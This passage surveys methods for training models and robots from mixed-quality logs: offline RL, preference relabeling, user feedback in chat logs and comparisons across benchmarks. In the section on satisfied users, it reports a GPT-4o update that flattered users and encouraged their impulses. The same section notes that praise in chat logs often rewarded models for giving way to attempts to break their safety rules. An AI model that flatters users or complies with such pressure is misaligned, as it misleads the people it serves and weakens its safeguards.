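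The discriminator can become biased when the trusted set is much smaller than the log. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) tries to correct this with an extra loss term. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting records by similarity to the trusted data gives little weight to helpful actions in situations the experts never visited, and proposes learning something closer to an advantage.

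Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, judge an action by where it leads. Their method, ILID, finds logged situations that resemble the experts' and keeps the few actions that came just before them. A robot that starts in an unfamiliar place can then learn how to reach a familiar one. The main assumption is that returning to where experts have been is better than acting at random.

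### Critiques instead of a single number

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, from July 2026, compares these methods with one that uses a richer signal. For each recorded action, a hand-written program describes in words how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict this description from the situation and action. The policy then clones the trusted demonstrations, with a penalty whenever its own action makes the description of the expert's action less likely than the expert's action did.

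The table gives success rates on four of the eight simulated tasks. The plain clone saw only the trusted demonstrations.

| Method | Sweep a block | Close a box | Push two blocks | Relocate a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 76.0% | 54.8% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| DWBC | 66.0% | 64.8% | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| DemoDICE | 68.4% | 82.0% | 3.6% | 65.2% |
| ILID | 92.4% | 69.6% | 28.4% | 80.8% |
| Language critiques | 90.0% | 80.4% | 47.2% | 71.2% |

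DWBC did worse than the plain clone on five of the eight tasks, so adding weighted data of mixed quality can easily do more harm than good. DemoDICE nearly always failed the task of pushing two blocks, which has several valid orders and targets. Critiques sometimes did much better than the plain clone and never did much worse.

The experimenters also removed the trusted set and built a substitute from sequences in which the program had labeled every action good. When the rule required only two good actions in a row, just 33% of the selected box-closing records came from real experts. The critique method still succeeded 71% of the time on that task, compared with 50% for a plain clone and 35% for DWBC. When the rule required ten in a row, filtering by the labels was enough for the block-sweeping task, where a plain clone of the selected records succeeded 95% of the time and the critique method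 88%.

Whoever wrote the program already knew what a good action looked like. When OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote the descriptions for the box-closing task instead, success fell from 80% to 55%, about the same as with randomly shuffled descriptions. Its judgments of whether an action was good matched the program's only 46% of the time. A current model might do much better, but until someone tests one, the result mainly supports using critiques from people who can specify the task.

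### Missing rewards and wrong ones

Some logs have rewards for only a few records. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving every unlabeled record the lowest possible reward, usually zero. That reward is wrong for the good records, but the method can still work. Suppose someone labels a random tenth of the invented log. With zeros for the rest, steady appears to succeed 8% of the time and gamble 4%. Both figures are ten times too low, but steady still ranks higher, and dividing the temperature by ten gives the same policy as before.

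Whether it works to score unlabeled records as zero depends on which records get labeled. If someone labels 10% of the steady choices but 30% of the gambles, the apparent rates become 8% and 12%, and the gamble looks better. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that separates this bias from the error due to having too few records. More unlabeled data reduces the error from too few records, which grows faster than the bias as tasks get longer. False zeros are therefore most likely to help in long tasks with few labels and a lot of unlabeled data. Yu and colleagues also reduce the bias by giving more weight to unlabeled records with high estimated values.

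A later version of the idea gives a reward of 1 to trusted demonstrations and 0 to everything else. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach robots to return to situations that experts had handled. In one test, a real robot had to assemble a lamp from unfamiliar starting positions. A policy cloned from the expert data succeeded 17.5% of the time, and a standard offline method with the new rewards only 10%. The rewards alone were not enough because two trajectories of camera images almost never pass through exactly the same point. Success rose to 82.5% when Huang and colleagues also let the policy use actions from similar-looking situations and made it respond more smoothly to small differences.

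Good results from such rewards do not show that the rewards were informative. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true ones. Policies trained with these wrong rewards still did well on several standard datasets, and some beat both a plain clone and a policy trained with the correct rewards.

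Their explanation is that offline methods are pessimistic about anything the log doesn't cover, so they favor behavior that stays within the log for a long time, and in many datasets staying there also means doing well. For example, a simulated hopping robot's recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the good ones, and a policy that avoids what the log doesn't cover learns to stay upright. The effect was weaker for IQL, a popular method that trains its policy with advantage weights, but IQL also did well with wrong rewards in some tests.

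This protection disappeared when the recordings varied in quality but all had the same length, and it was weak when many different policies had produced the data. Large human logs resemble data from many policies, so learning from them probably depends more on accurate rewards than the standard benchmarks suggest. In the invented log, where every episode is one choice long, reversing the rewards at a temperature of 0.1 would cut steady choices to 1.3% and success to 40.5%.

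Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. If the policy performs as well with every reward set to zero as with the real rewards, its performance is due to how people collected the data.

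## Turning logs into preferences

Judging which of two actions was better is often easier than scoring either one. Many logs contain such comparisons, although nobody set out to make them. Voters on a forum rank the answers to a question, and a customer who writes "no, I meant the other invoice" has found fault with a particular reply. Preference relabeling trains a model on these comparisons.

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a score $u_i$ and assumes that

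$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded results as probable as possible. The probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, each item wins half the time, and with a gap of 3, the higher-scoring one wins 95% of the time.

Suppose we pair a random steady episode with a random gamble from the invented log and call a success better than a failure. The steady episode wins $0.8\times0.6=48\%$ of the pairs and the gamble wins $0.4\times0.2=8\%$. The other 44% are ties, which this version discards. Steady episodes win six times as often as they lose, so the score gap is $\ln 6=1.79$.

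We can then train a policy to maximize the score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the clone $\mu$. The best such policy is $\pi(a)\propto\mu(a)\,e^{u_a/\beta}$, which is the exponential weighting formula with the score in place of the advantage. At $\beta=1$ it chooses steady 81% of the time and succeeds 72.5% of the time. Keeping only the successes doubled the odds of steady, but comparisons multiply them by six because they also use the failures, which are three times as common after a gamble as after steady.

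Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same policy without a separate score. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to a prompt $x$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score built from the policy's own probabilities.

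Comparing returns is less vulnerable to luck than requesting a high return. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, the safe action wins 90% of random pairs, so it gets the higher score. But a comparison discards the size of the difference. An action with a 60% chance of returning 0.51 and a 40% chance of returning nothing beats a guaranteed 0.5 in 60% of pairs, although it averages only 0.31.

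### Going beyond the best demonstration

Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 meters per second, ranked in that order from worst to best. A policy that imitates the best recording runs at 3 meters per second. A score fitted to the ranking probably increases with speed, so training a policy to maximize that score will favor running faster than the robot does in any recording.

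Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to every situation, and a trajectory's score $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards. The Bradley–Terry loss over all ranked pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_j)-\hat R(\tau_i)\big)$$

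where $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. A policy then learns by trial and error in a simulator to maximize $\hat r$.

The demonstrations of running robots came from saved versions of a program that was still learning. For some tests, the experimenters kept only the worst nine demonstrations. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but gave the network only the order. To get enough training examples, they drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments and gave each segment the rank of the demonstration it came from. This assumes that segments from better demonstrations are usually better. The resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

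T-REX also worked when a learner's attempts were ranked only by the order in which it made them. A log with dates and usernames could supply that kind of ranking without anyone having to rank the attempts, assuming people improve with practice. In either case, the ranking is the anchor assumption. It rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, and reversing the ranking would reverse the reward.

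Extrapolation can also happen in the invented log. Suppose an analyst knows who is skilled but has no outcomes, and ranks every skilled episode above every unskilled one. A skilled player's steady choice is ranked above an unskilled player's gamble in $0.9\times0.7=63\%$ of the pairs, and a skilled player's gamble is ranked above an unskilled player's steady choice in $0.1\times0.3=3\%$. The odds of steady rise by a factor of 21. At $\beta=1$ the policy plays steady 94% of the time and succeeds 77.5% of the time, slightly more than the skilled players' 76%. The comparison exaggerates whatever distinguishes the skilled players, so the policy would also exaggerate a harmless or rude habit that set them apart.

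### When extrapolation goes wrong

A second paper from the same year, by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, gives a condition that guarantees an improvement over the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal{D})>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrations' return. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the situations the trained policy encounters differ from those the best policy encounters, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If the largest error is 0.05, the last term is 10, so the demonstrations must fall at least 10 points short of the best possible return.

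The largest error counts even if it occurs in situations that no demonstration reached, and an extrapolating policy is likely to enter those situations. For example, a robot can learn from slow runs that faster is better, but those runs don't show the speed at which it falls over.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) tested T-REX again on simulated tasks, using both the original version and one that built the reward from a short list of hand-chosen features, such as the lander's speed and angle. The table shows the returns.

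| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Land a spacecraft, program's demonstrations | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Land a spacecraft, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

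The original version beat the average demonstration on three tasks, but it beat the best demonstration only on the pole task. When trained on human landings, it scored lower than the worst human, whose return was −419. The human data were hard for every standard method (plain cloning also fell, to −75), and Shah and colleagues did little tuning.

Their explanation is that a policy that strongly optimizes a learned reward tends to perfect one or two features and neglect the rest. On the cart task, T-REX kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had. Shah and colleagues instead propose penalizing the policy for every feature on which it fails to beat a demonstration by a margin. One version of this method scored 193 on the human landings. The method needs a list of features for which less is known to be better, which is a lot of outside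 information, but it stops the policy from improving one feature while doing disastrously on another.

### Rankings made with noise

D-REX, the method in the second 2019 paper, generates the ranking that T-REX needs someone to provide. It trains a clone, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. It then applies T-REX to the ranked trajectories. A feature that becomes rarer as the noise grows is probably good, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behavior and that more noise makes the clone's behavior steadily worse.

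This premise fails in the invented log. A clone of the log plays steady 42% of the time, while a player who chooses at random plays steady 50% of the time and succeeds more often. Ranking the clone above the random player makes gambles look better, and at $\beta=1$ the resulting policy plays steady only 34% of the time. A clone sampled at a temperature of 0.5 plays steady just as often. With only one decision, D-REX amplifies the most common choice, as sampling at a low temperature does.

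D-REX can learn more from longer tasks, where noise has consequences. A walking robot with noise added to its actions falls over, and the network can learn that lying on the ground is bad without anyone labeling it. In 2019, D-REX clearly surpassed its demonstrators on several simulated robots and Atari games. But Pan and colleagues caution that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. They also point out that D-REX assumes demonstrations of similar quality, and mixed logs don't meet that assumption.

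### Coarse grades for operators

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons to decide which demonstrations to keep. The data were 300 demonstrations of robomimic's Square task from six operators, each graded good, okay or bad. Three operators, one from each grade, supplied a labeled half. The other three supplied an unlabeled half, from which the method had to pick 50 demonstrations.

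The method, L2D, cuts each demonstration into short segments and trains a network to score segments from better operators above segments from worse ones. Like T-REX, it assumes that every part of a demonstration shares its quality. This is often false on Square, where every demonstration ends with the nut on the rod and the last few movements look much alike whoever makes them. L2D therefore also learns that opening and closing segments are similar across grades, and it gives the network each segment's position in the demonstration.

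| Selection of 50 from new operators | Good | Okay | Bad | Clone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Plain comparisons, as in T-REX | 27 | 20 | 3 | 38% |
| L2D | 39 | 8 | 3 | 44% |
| True grades | 50 | 0 | 0 | 46% |

The network's grades therefore carried over to operators who were not in its training data. When the unlabeled demonstrations came from operators who were, L2D's clone matched the 66% reached by a clone trained with the true grades. Kuhar and colleagues compared L2D with random selection but not with training on all 150 unlabeled demonstrations. Training on all of them is the more demanding comparison, because in the later tests in *CuraEval* no selection significantly beat the full data on Square.

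### Upvotes on answers to the same post

Forum votes are an easy source of comparisons for language models, but raw counts are misleading because they depend on how many people see a post. A mediocre joke under a popular post can collect more votes than the best answer to an obscure question. Comparing only answers to the same post removes this difference in audience.

Timing is a second problem, because earlier answers have more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums. An answer counts as better only if it was posted later and still has the higher score.

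This rule assumes that voters saw both answers and voted for the more helpful one. But people may stop reading after the first few answers, and on many forums a witty remark gets more votes than a careful explanation. Vote totals also combine the preferences of people with different tastes.

### Complaints, edits and repeated requests

Chat logs contain another kind of comparison. If a user edits a model's draft, the edited version is presumably better for that user. If the user complains, the reply was presumably worse than some other reply the model could have given. A repeated request is harder to interpret, since the user may be dissatisfied with the first reply or may just want another, such as a second poem.

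Such reactions are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a log of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried an earlier request again with some feedback in about 26.5% of the messages and without any in 4.8%, and they expressed praise in only 1.3%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of the messages were new attempts with feedback.

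Finding the feedback reliably is hard. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels for every user message in 108 conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The human labelers agreed fairly well, so the difficulty seems to be mostly in automating the labeling. Today's stronger models would probably do better.

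### Whether a correction marks a worse reply

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, a paper from November, state the premise behind this work as a formula. If $R_u(y,x)$ is user $u$'s satisfaction with reply $y$ to request $x$, they assume that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t,x)-R_u(Y_{t-1},x)\mid\text{the user gave feedback in between}\big]>0$$

In words, the reply after a user's feedback is better on average than the one before it.

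Liu and colleagues used a reward model (a network trained to score replies) to compare the replies before and after a user's complaint in 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS, a log of people trying out chatbots. The model scored the later reply higher in 58% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in 25% when it was given only the original request. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the later reply scored higher in 74% of cases when the model was given the complaint.

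The gap between 58% and 25% arises partly because feedback often changes the request. A user who asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis hasn't shown that the first plot was a bad answer to the original request. The later reply may also contain only the fix, which looks odd on its own. So the premise holds weakly for the request as the user later clarified it, and may fail for the original request.

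A second comparison casts doubt on whether the replies that drew complaints were worse than others. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new replies to the original requests, and the reward model scored them higher than the old ones in 86% of the exchanges with complaints and 88% of randomly chosen exchanges. The new replies won so often that a modest difference between the two groups might not show, but there is no sign of a large one.

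Random errors weaken a preference signal without reversing it. If random errors reversed 42% of the comparisons in the invented log, steady would still win more often, but the score gap would shrink from 1.79 to 0.23. The policy at $\beta=1$ would play steady 48% of the time instead of 81%. A weaker penalty could make up for that. Systematic errors are worse, because neither more data nor a different penalty removes them.

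### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per run. In most runs, they trained the models to imitate new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote with or without being given the user's complaint. In another run, they trained on the logged replies with a preference method called KTO, which encourages replies that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results with WildChat.

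| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized replies (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

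Using the content of the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but clearly hurt performance on the complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, it helped only one of the two models on MT-Bench and again lowered WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that it teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts when the request already spells out what the user wants. This explanation is likely because the training examples pair the first request with a reply that reflects information from a later message, so the model learns to add things the user hasn't asked for yet.

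In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results on WildBench by using complaints only to identify bad replies. In their version of WildChat, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. For each complaint, they used the logged reply as the rejected answer and had the model in training write a new, preferred answer with the complaint in view. After a round of DPO, they generated new preferred answers and repeated the process.

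Two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. SPIN, a rival method, treated replies that had satisfied users as the preferred answers and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. With SPIN, the model's score fell to 37.9. The satisfying replies came from older chatbots, so SPIN may have taught the model to imitate a weaker one.

On a second test, AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT raised the model's win rate by 9 points, but by only 3 after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Neither rival method used logged replies that had drawn no complaint as the rejected answers. Without that control, DRIFT's benefit could come from teaching the model not to write like an old chatbot, regardless of whether users were dissatisfied with the replies.

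Jin and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a model rewrites a reply based on the user's follow-up and then learns to prefer the rewrite. They also gave the model a summary of each user's tastes. In their own test, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones in 54.9% of comparisons, up from about 32% for the untrained model. Ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

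Most of that gain depended on a reward model, which filtered out poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original. Training on the users' follow-ups added 23.4 points with this filtering but only 2.5 without it. The follow-ups may have helped so little on their own partly because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the log with replies by Llama 3.1, the model they were training. This paired many complaints with replies that the user had never seen.

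A separate experiment tested the effect of accurate feedback. Simulated users relied on error labels from human experts to point out the step where a mathematical solution went wrong, but didn't give the right answer. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

UPSHIFT doesn't train the model at all. For each of a user's past conversations, it subtracts the model's internal representation of the first reply from that of a reply after feedback. It then averages the differences:

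$$v_u=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,\text{after}}-h_{s,\text{first}}\big)$$

When the same user asks something new, the software adds a multiple of $v_u$ to the model's activations. Ideally, changes specific to one topic cancel out, while changes the user asks for repeatedly remain.

The experimenters tested this with 40 users simulated by a language model, each of whom held 60 conversations. A judge that knew the user's profile compared replies on new topics. On the smaller of two models, the best setting raised the Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, and a gap of 241 points means winning about 80% of comparisons. Reversing the sign of $v_u$ made replies much worse, so the direction of change carries information.

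It is unclear how personal that information is. In a check on five users, a user's own direction rated only 32 to 72 points above directions from other users, so much of the improvement may be something most of the simulated users liked. Simulated users also give feedback because they are instructed to, whereas real users often give up and leave.

### What silence means

Most users never react to a reply, and it is tempting to count silence as a mild complaint. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why this fails, using the example of a "copy" button. They write

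$$Y=Y^*\cdot T$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the reply, $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to react to it, and $Y$ is 1 if the user copies it. Only $Y$ appears in the log. A reply that nobody copied may have been disliked, or liked by someone with no reason to copy it.

Users' tendency to react also varies with the kind of reply. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, while they like 90% of conversational replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like. The copy rates are then 30% and 4.5%, so a model that counts silence as dislike would rate factual answers much higher, even though users like them less often. Comparing answers to the same prompt, as the Reddit dataset does, avoids this bias if people are equally likely to react to either answer.

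The proposed correction, ImplicitRM, estimates both quantities for each reply. If $\hat y$ is the estimated probability that the user liked it and $\hat t$ the estimated probability of being disposed to react, then the probability that an uncopied reply was liked is

$$\frac{\hat y(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat y\,\hat t}$$

If the factual answer isn't copied, the estimated chance that it was liked falls from 60% to 43%. For the casual reply, the estimate falls only from 90% to 89.5%. Training then counts each uncopied reply as partly liked and partly disliked, so the factual answer counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked.

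On three datasets, the corrected scores explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the datasets' own ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when silence counted as dislike. The correction helped most when reactions were rare, as they usually are in chat logs. But the experimenters simulated the silence by hiding ratings that the datasets contained.

Another difficulty with the formula is that the log shows only how often users copy each kind of reply, which is the product of $\hat y$ and $\hat t$. A copy rate of 4.5% could mean that 90% of users like the reply and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 90% of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but copy rates alone can't confirm that they are. In their simulation, the chance of a reaction depended on the true rating, so confusing the two quantities may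 have done less damage than it would in a real log.

### Satisfied users and flattery

Even a perfect record of user satisfaction would be only a proxy for quality. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average in both of their logs. In the examples they read, some users praised a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, in which users complimented it to encourage it to go further. A model trained to earn praise from that log would learn to comply with such attempts.

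Complaints can have the same effect. If a user rejects a correct answer because it is unwelcome, the resulting preference pair trains the model to abandon that answer. The simulated mathematics users could not cause this problem because they complained only about real errors.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

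The main tests in the chat-log studies would not reveal such a problem, because they measure which reply a judge prefers, and a judge may prefer flattery. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *UPSHIFT* that users may favor unwarranted confidence, flattery or unsafe content, and they advise against optimizing such preferences unconditionally. A developer needs a separate measure of truth or harm to follow that advice.

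### Preferences over pretraining text

Comparisons can also replace imitation during pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, split web documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The candidate continuations are the original 128 tokens, a rewrite of them by a stronger model, and up to 16 continuations by the model in training. A judge, also a stronger model, scores the candidates, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

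The researchers continued training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters in this way, with separate runs for quality, factual accuracy and safety.

| Measure | Before | More ordinary pretraining | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, wins against the starting model | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training in the quality and accuracy runs and also graded most of the results, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to its preferences. The quality run also raised the average on eight standard tests that need no judge, from 47.6% to 50.8%, a much smaller improvement. A model trained to imitate its own single continuations, with no judge to choose between them, soon produced meaningless strings of words.

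In the safety run, the documents were deliberately unsafe. The model still received their openings as context but learned to continue them safely, so it was exposed to bad conduct without being trained to copy it. This avoids a drawback of filtering, which removes the bad situation along with the bad response.

Early in training, the judge usually chose the human or rewritten continuation, but it increasingly chose the model's own as training went on. In the quality run, it chose only among the model's 16 continuations, so the documents supplied situations but no behavior to imitate, and the judge alone decided what was good. Training for safety didn't improve accuracy, or vice versa, so whoever writes the judge's instructions has to name every quality they want.

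## Tests of several methods on the same data

Conditioning has worked well for robots and weighting for Pokémon battles, but those results come from different logs, models and tests, so they don't show which method a developer should choose. A few studies keep the log fixed and change only the method. The best method varies between them, mostly because they differ in their labels, how much luck affects outcomes, and how much good data they have.

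### StarCraft II replays

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) compared more than a dozen methods on one log of 1.4 million ranked human games of *StarCraft II*, all between players in the top 22%. A player has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, because an action combines a command with the units that carry it out, a target and the time until the next action.

Every model received the player's rating as an input, and the experimenters set it to the highest value when they ran the models, so even the plain clone was conditioned on skill. The table shows how often clones trained on different parts of the log beat the strongest built-in opponent that follows the rules. Each record in the log is one player's side of one game.

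| Training data | Records | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Wins by players rated above 6000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| All games, then wins by players rated above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

The filter for players above 6000 kept only 2.3% of the log. Training ran for the same number of steps in the first three rows, so the filtered clones trained on the same few games repeatedly. In another test, a clone trained on a tenth of the log did almost as well as one trained on all of it, while much smaller samples were clearly worse. A looser filter might therefore have done less damage.

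Fine-tuning on the best wins largely avoids this loss of coverage, and Faynt's training in 2026 followed the same order. The fine-tuning also added 10% more training, but the plain clone had already stopped improving, so the extra training probably doesn't explain the gain. Later evidence from robots also favors keeping the whole log, since no selected subset in *CuraEval* (2026) significantly beat the full set.

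Keeping only wins made the filtered clone worse because a win is a poor label for good play. As Mathieu and colleagues point out, the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. Matchmaking pairs players of similar skill, so a filter for wins keeps about half of everyone's play and leaves the mix of skill levels unchanged. The filter also keeps all of the winner's recorded actions, good or bad, and there are over a thousand of them in an average game. It therefore halved an already small dataset and only slightly improved the quality of the play in it.

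Conditioning on a win made no difference, and the model seemed to ignore that input. In a long game, conditioning on a win, like filtering for wins, barely changes the probability of any single command, so a network that ignores the input has almost the same training loss as one that uses it. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the result to unpredictable opponents and the method's inability to combine good parts of different games, two of the failures that Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyzed in 2022.

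### Using a fixed estimate of the chance of winning

Mathieu and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression and several other methods that weight or select actions by their estimated value. None beat the clones. The methods that beat the clones first trained a network $V(s)$ to predict the final result from each situation in the log, then kept it fixed.

One of these, offline actor-critic, starts from the clone and gives each logged action the weight

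$$w_t=\rho_t\big(\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)+r_{t+1}\big)$$

where $r$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 until the game ends) and $\gamma$ discounts later results. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the clone's. The weight is positive if the player's prospects improved after the action and negative if they got worse. A negative weight makes training push the action's probability down, whereas exponential weights are always positive.

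Another successful method keeps the cloned policy unchanged and uses the value network to search possible continuations during play. The table compares the methods at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which raised the plain clone's win rate from 84% to 88%.

| Method | Elo rating | Games won against the built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1380 | 88% |
| Clone fine-tuned on top wins | 1485 | 95% |
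| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Search with the value network | 1578 | 95% |

Actor-critic is rated 168 points above the plain clone, which corresponds to winning about 72% of games against it. The full AlphaStar system, which also practiced by playing, is rated 2968 on the same scale, so no method came close to making up for the lack of practice.

Actor-critic worked only with a fixed value network. When the network tracked the value of the changing policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell. Training the policy on the results of search also failed, because the policy collapsed onto a few overvalued actions. But Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated rounds of improvement could beat cloning on Atari games. Atari has at most 18 actions per step, so a log covers them far better.

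The reason the weighting methods failed is less clear. Some of them also estimated the value of the logged play, but for every action instead of every situation, which is much harder with $10^{26}$ possible actions. Advantage-weighted regression needs only the values of situations, so that difficulty can't explain its failure. Mathieu and colleagues say they may have missed changes that would have made these methods work.

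Later evidence suggests that the failure was specific to the StarCraft setup. In Metamon's 2025 Pokémon tests, all three weighting formulas beat plain imitation. A Pokémon player chooses among a handful of options each turn, so it is easier to estimate which one is better. The StarCraft imitation model was also harder to beat, because it trained only on games by fairly good players and could use their ratings.

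### Toxic text, personal data and untidy code

In language models, the order was almost the reverse. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to avoid toxic text, avoid personal data such as email addresses, or write Python code that follows the standard style guide. For each goal, an automatic tool scored every sentence or line of the training text. They compared plain pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

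- Filtering removes documents with poor average scores and repeats the rest.
- Quality tags put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, and the user asks for "good".
- Unlikelihood training imitates the good sentences but lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones, by maximizing $\log(1-\pi(\text{token}))$.
- Reward weighting multiplies each sentence's loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its score.
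- Advantage weighting does the same after subtracting a predicted score from $R$.

Quality tags lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and gave the best result on personal data. Filtering was best on code style and competitive on the other tests. Unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity. The two weighting methods helped only slightly.

Korbak and colleagues measured the models' ability by fine-tuning them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The table gives the average scores. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

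| Pretraining method | Trained to avoid toxicity | Trained to avoid personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Quality tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Tags hardly reduced the model's ability on these tests. Filtering looks nearly as good here, but on personal data and code it moved the model's predictions further than any other method did from those of a much stronger model. On programming problems, however, filtering matched plain pretraining on one of the two measures and tags did not.

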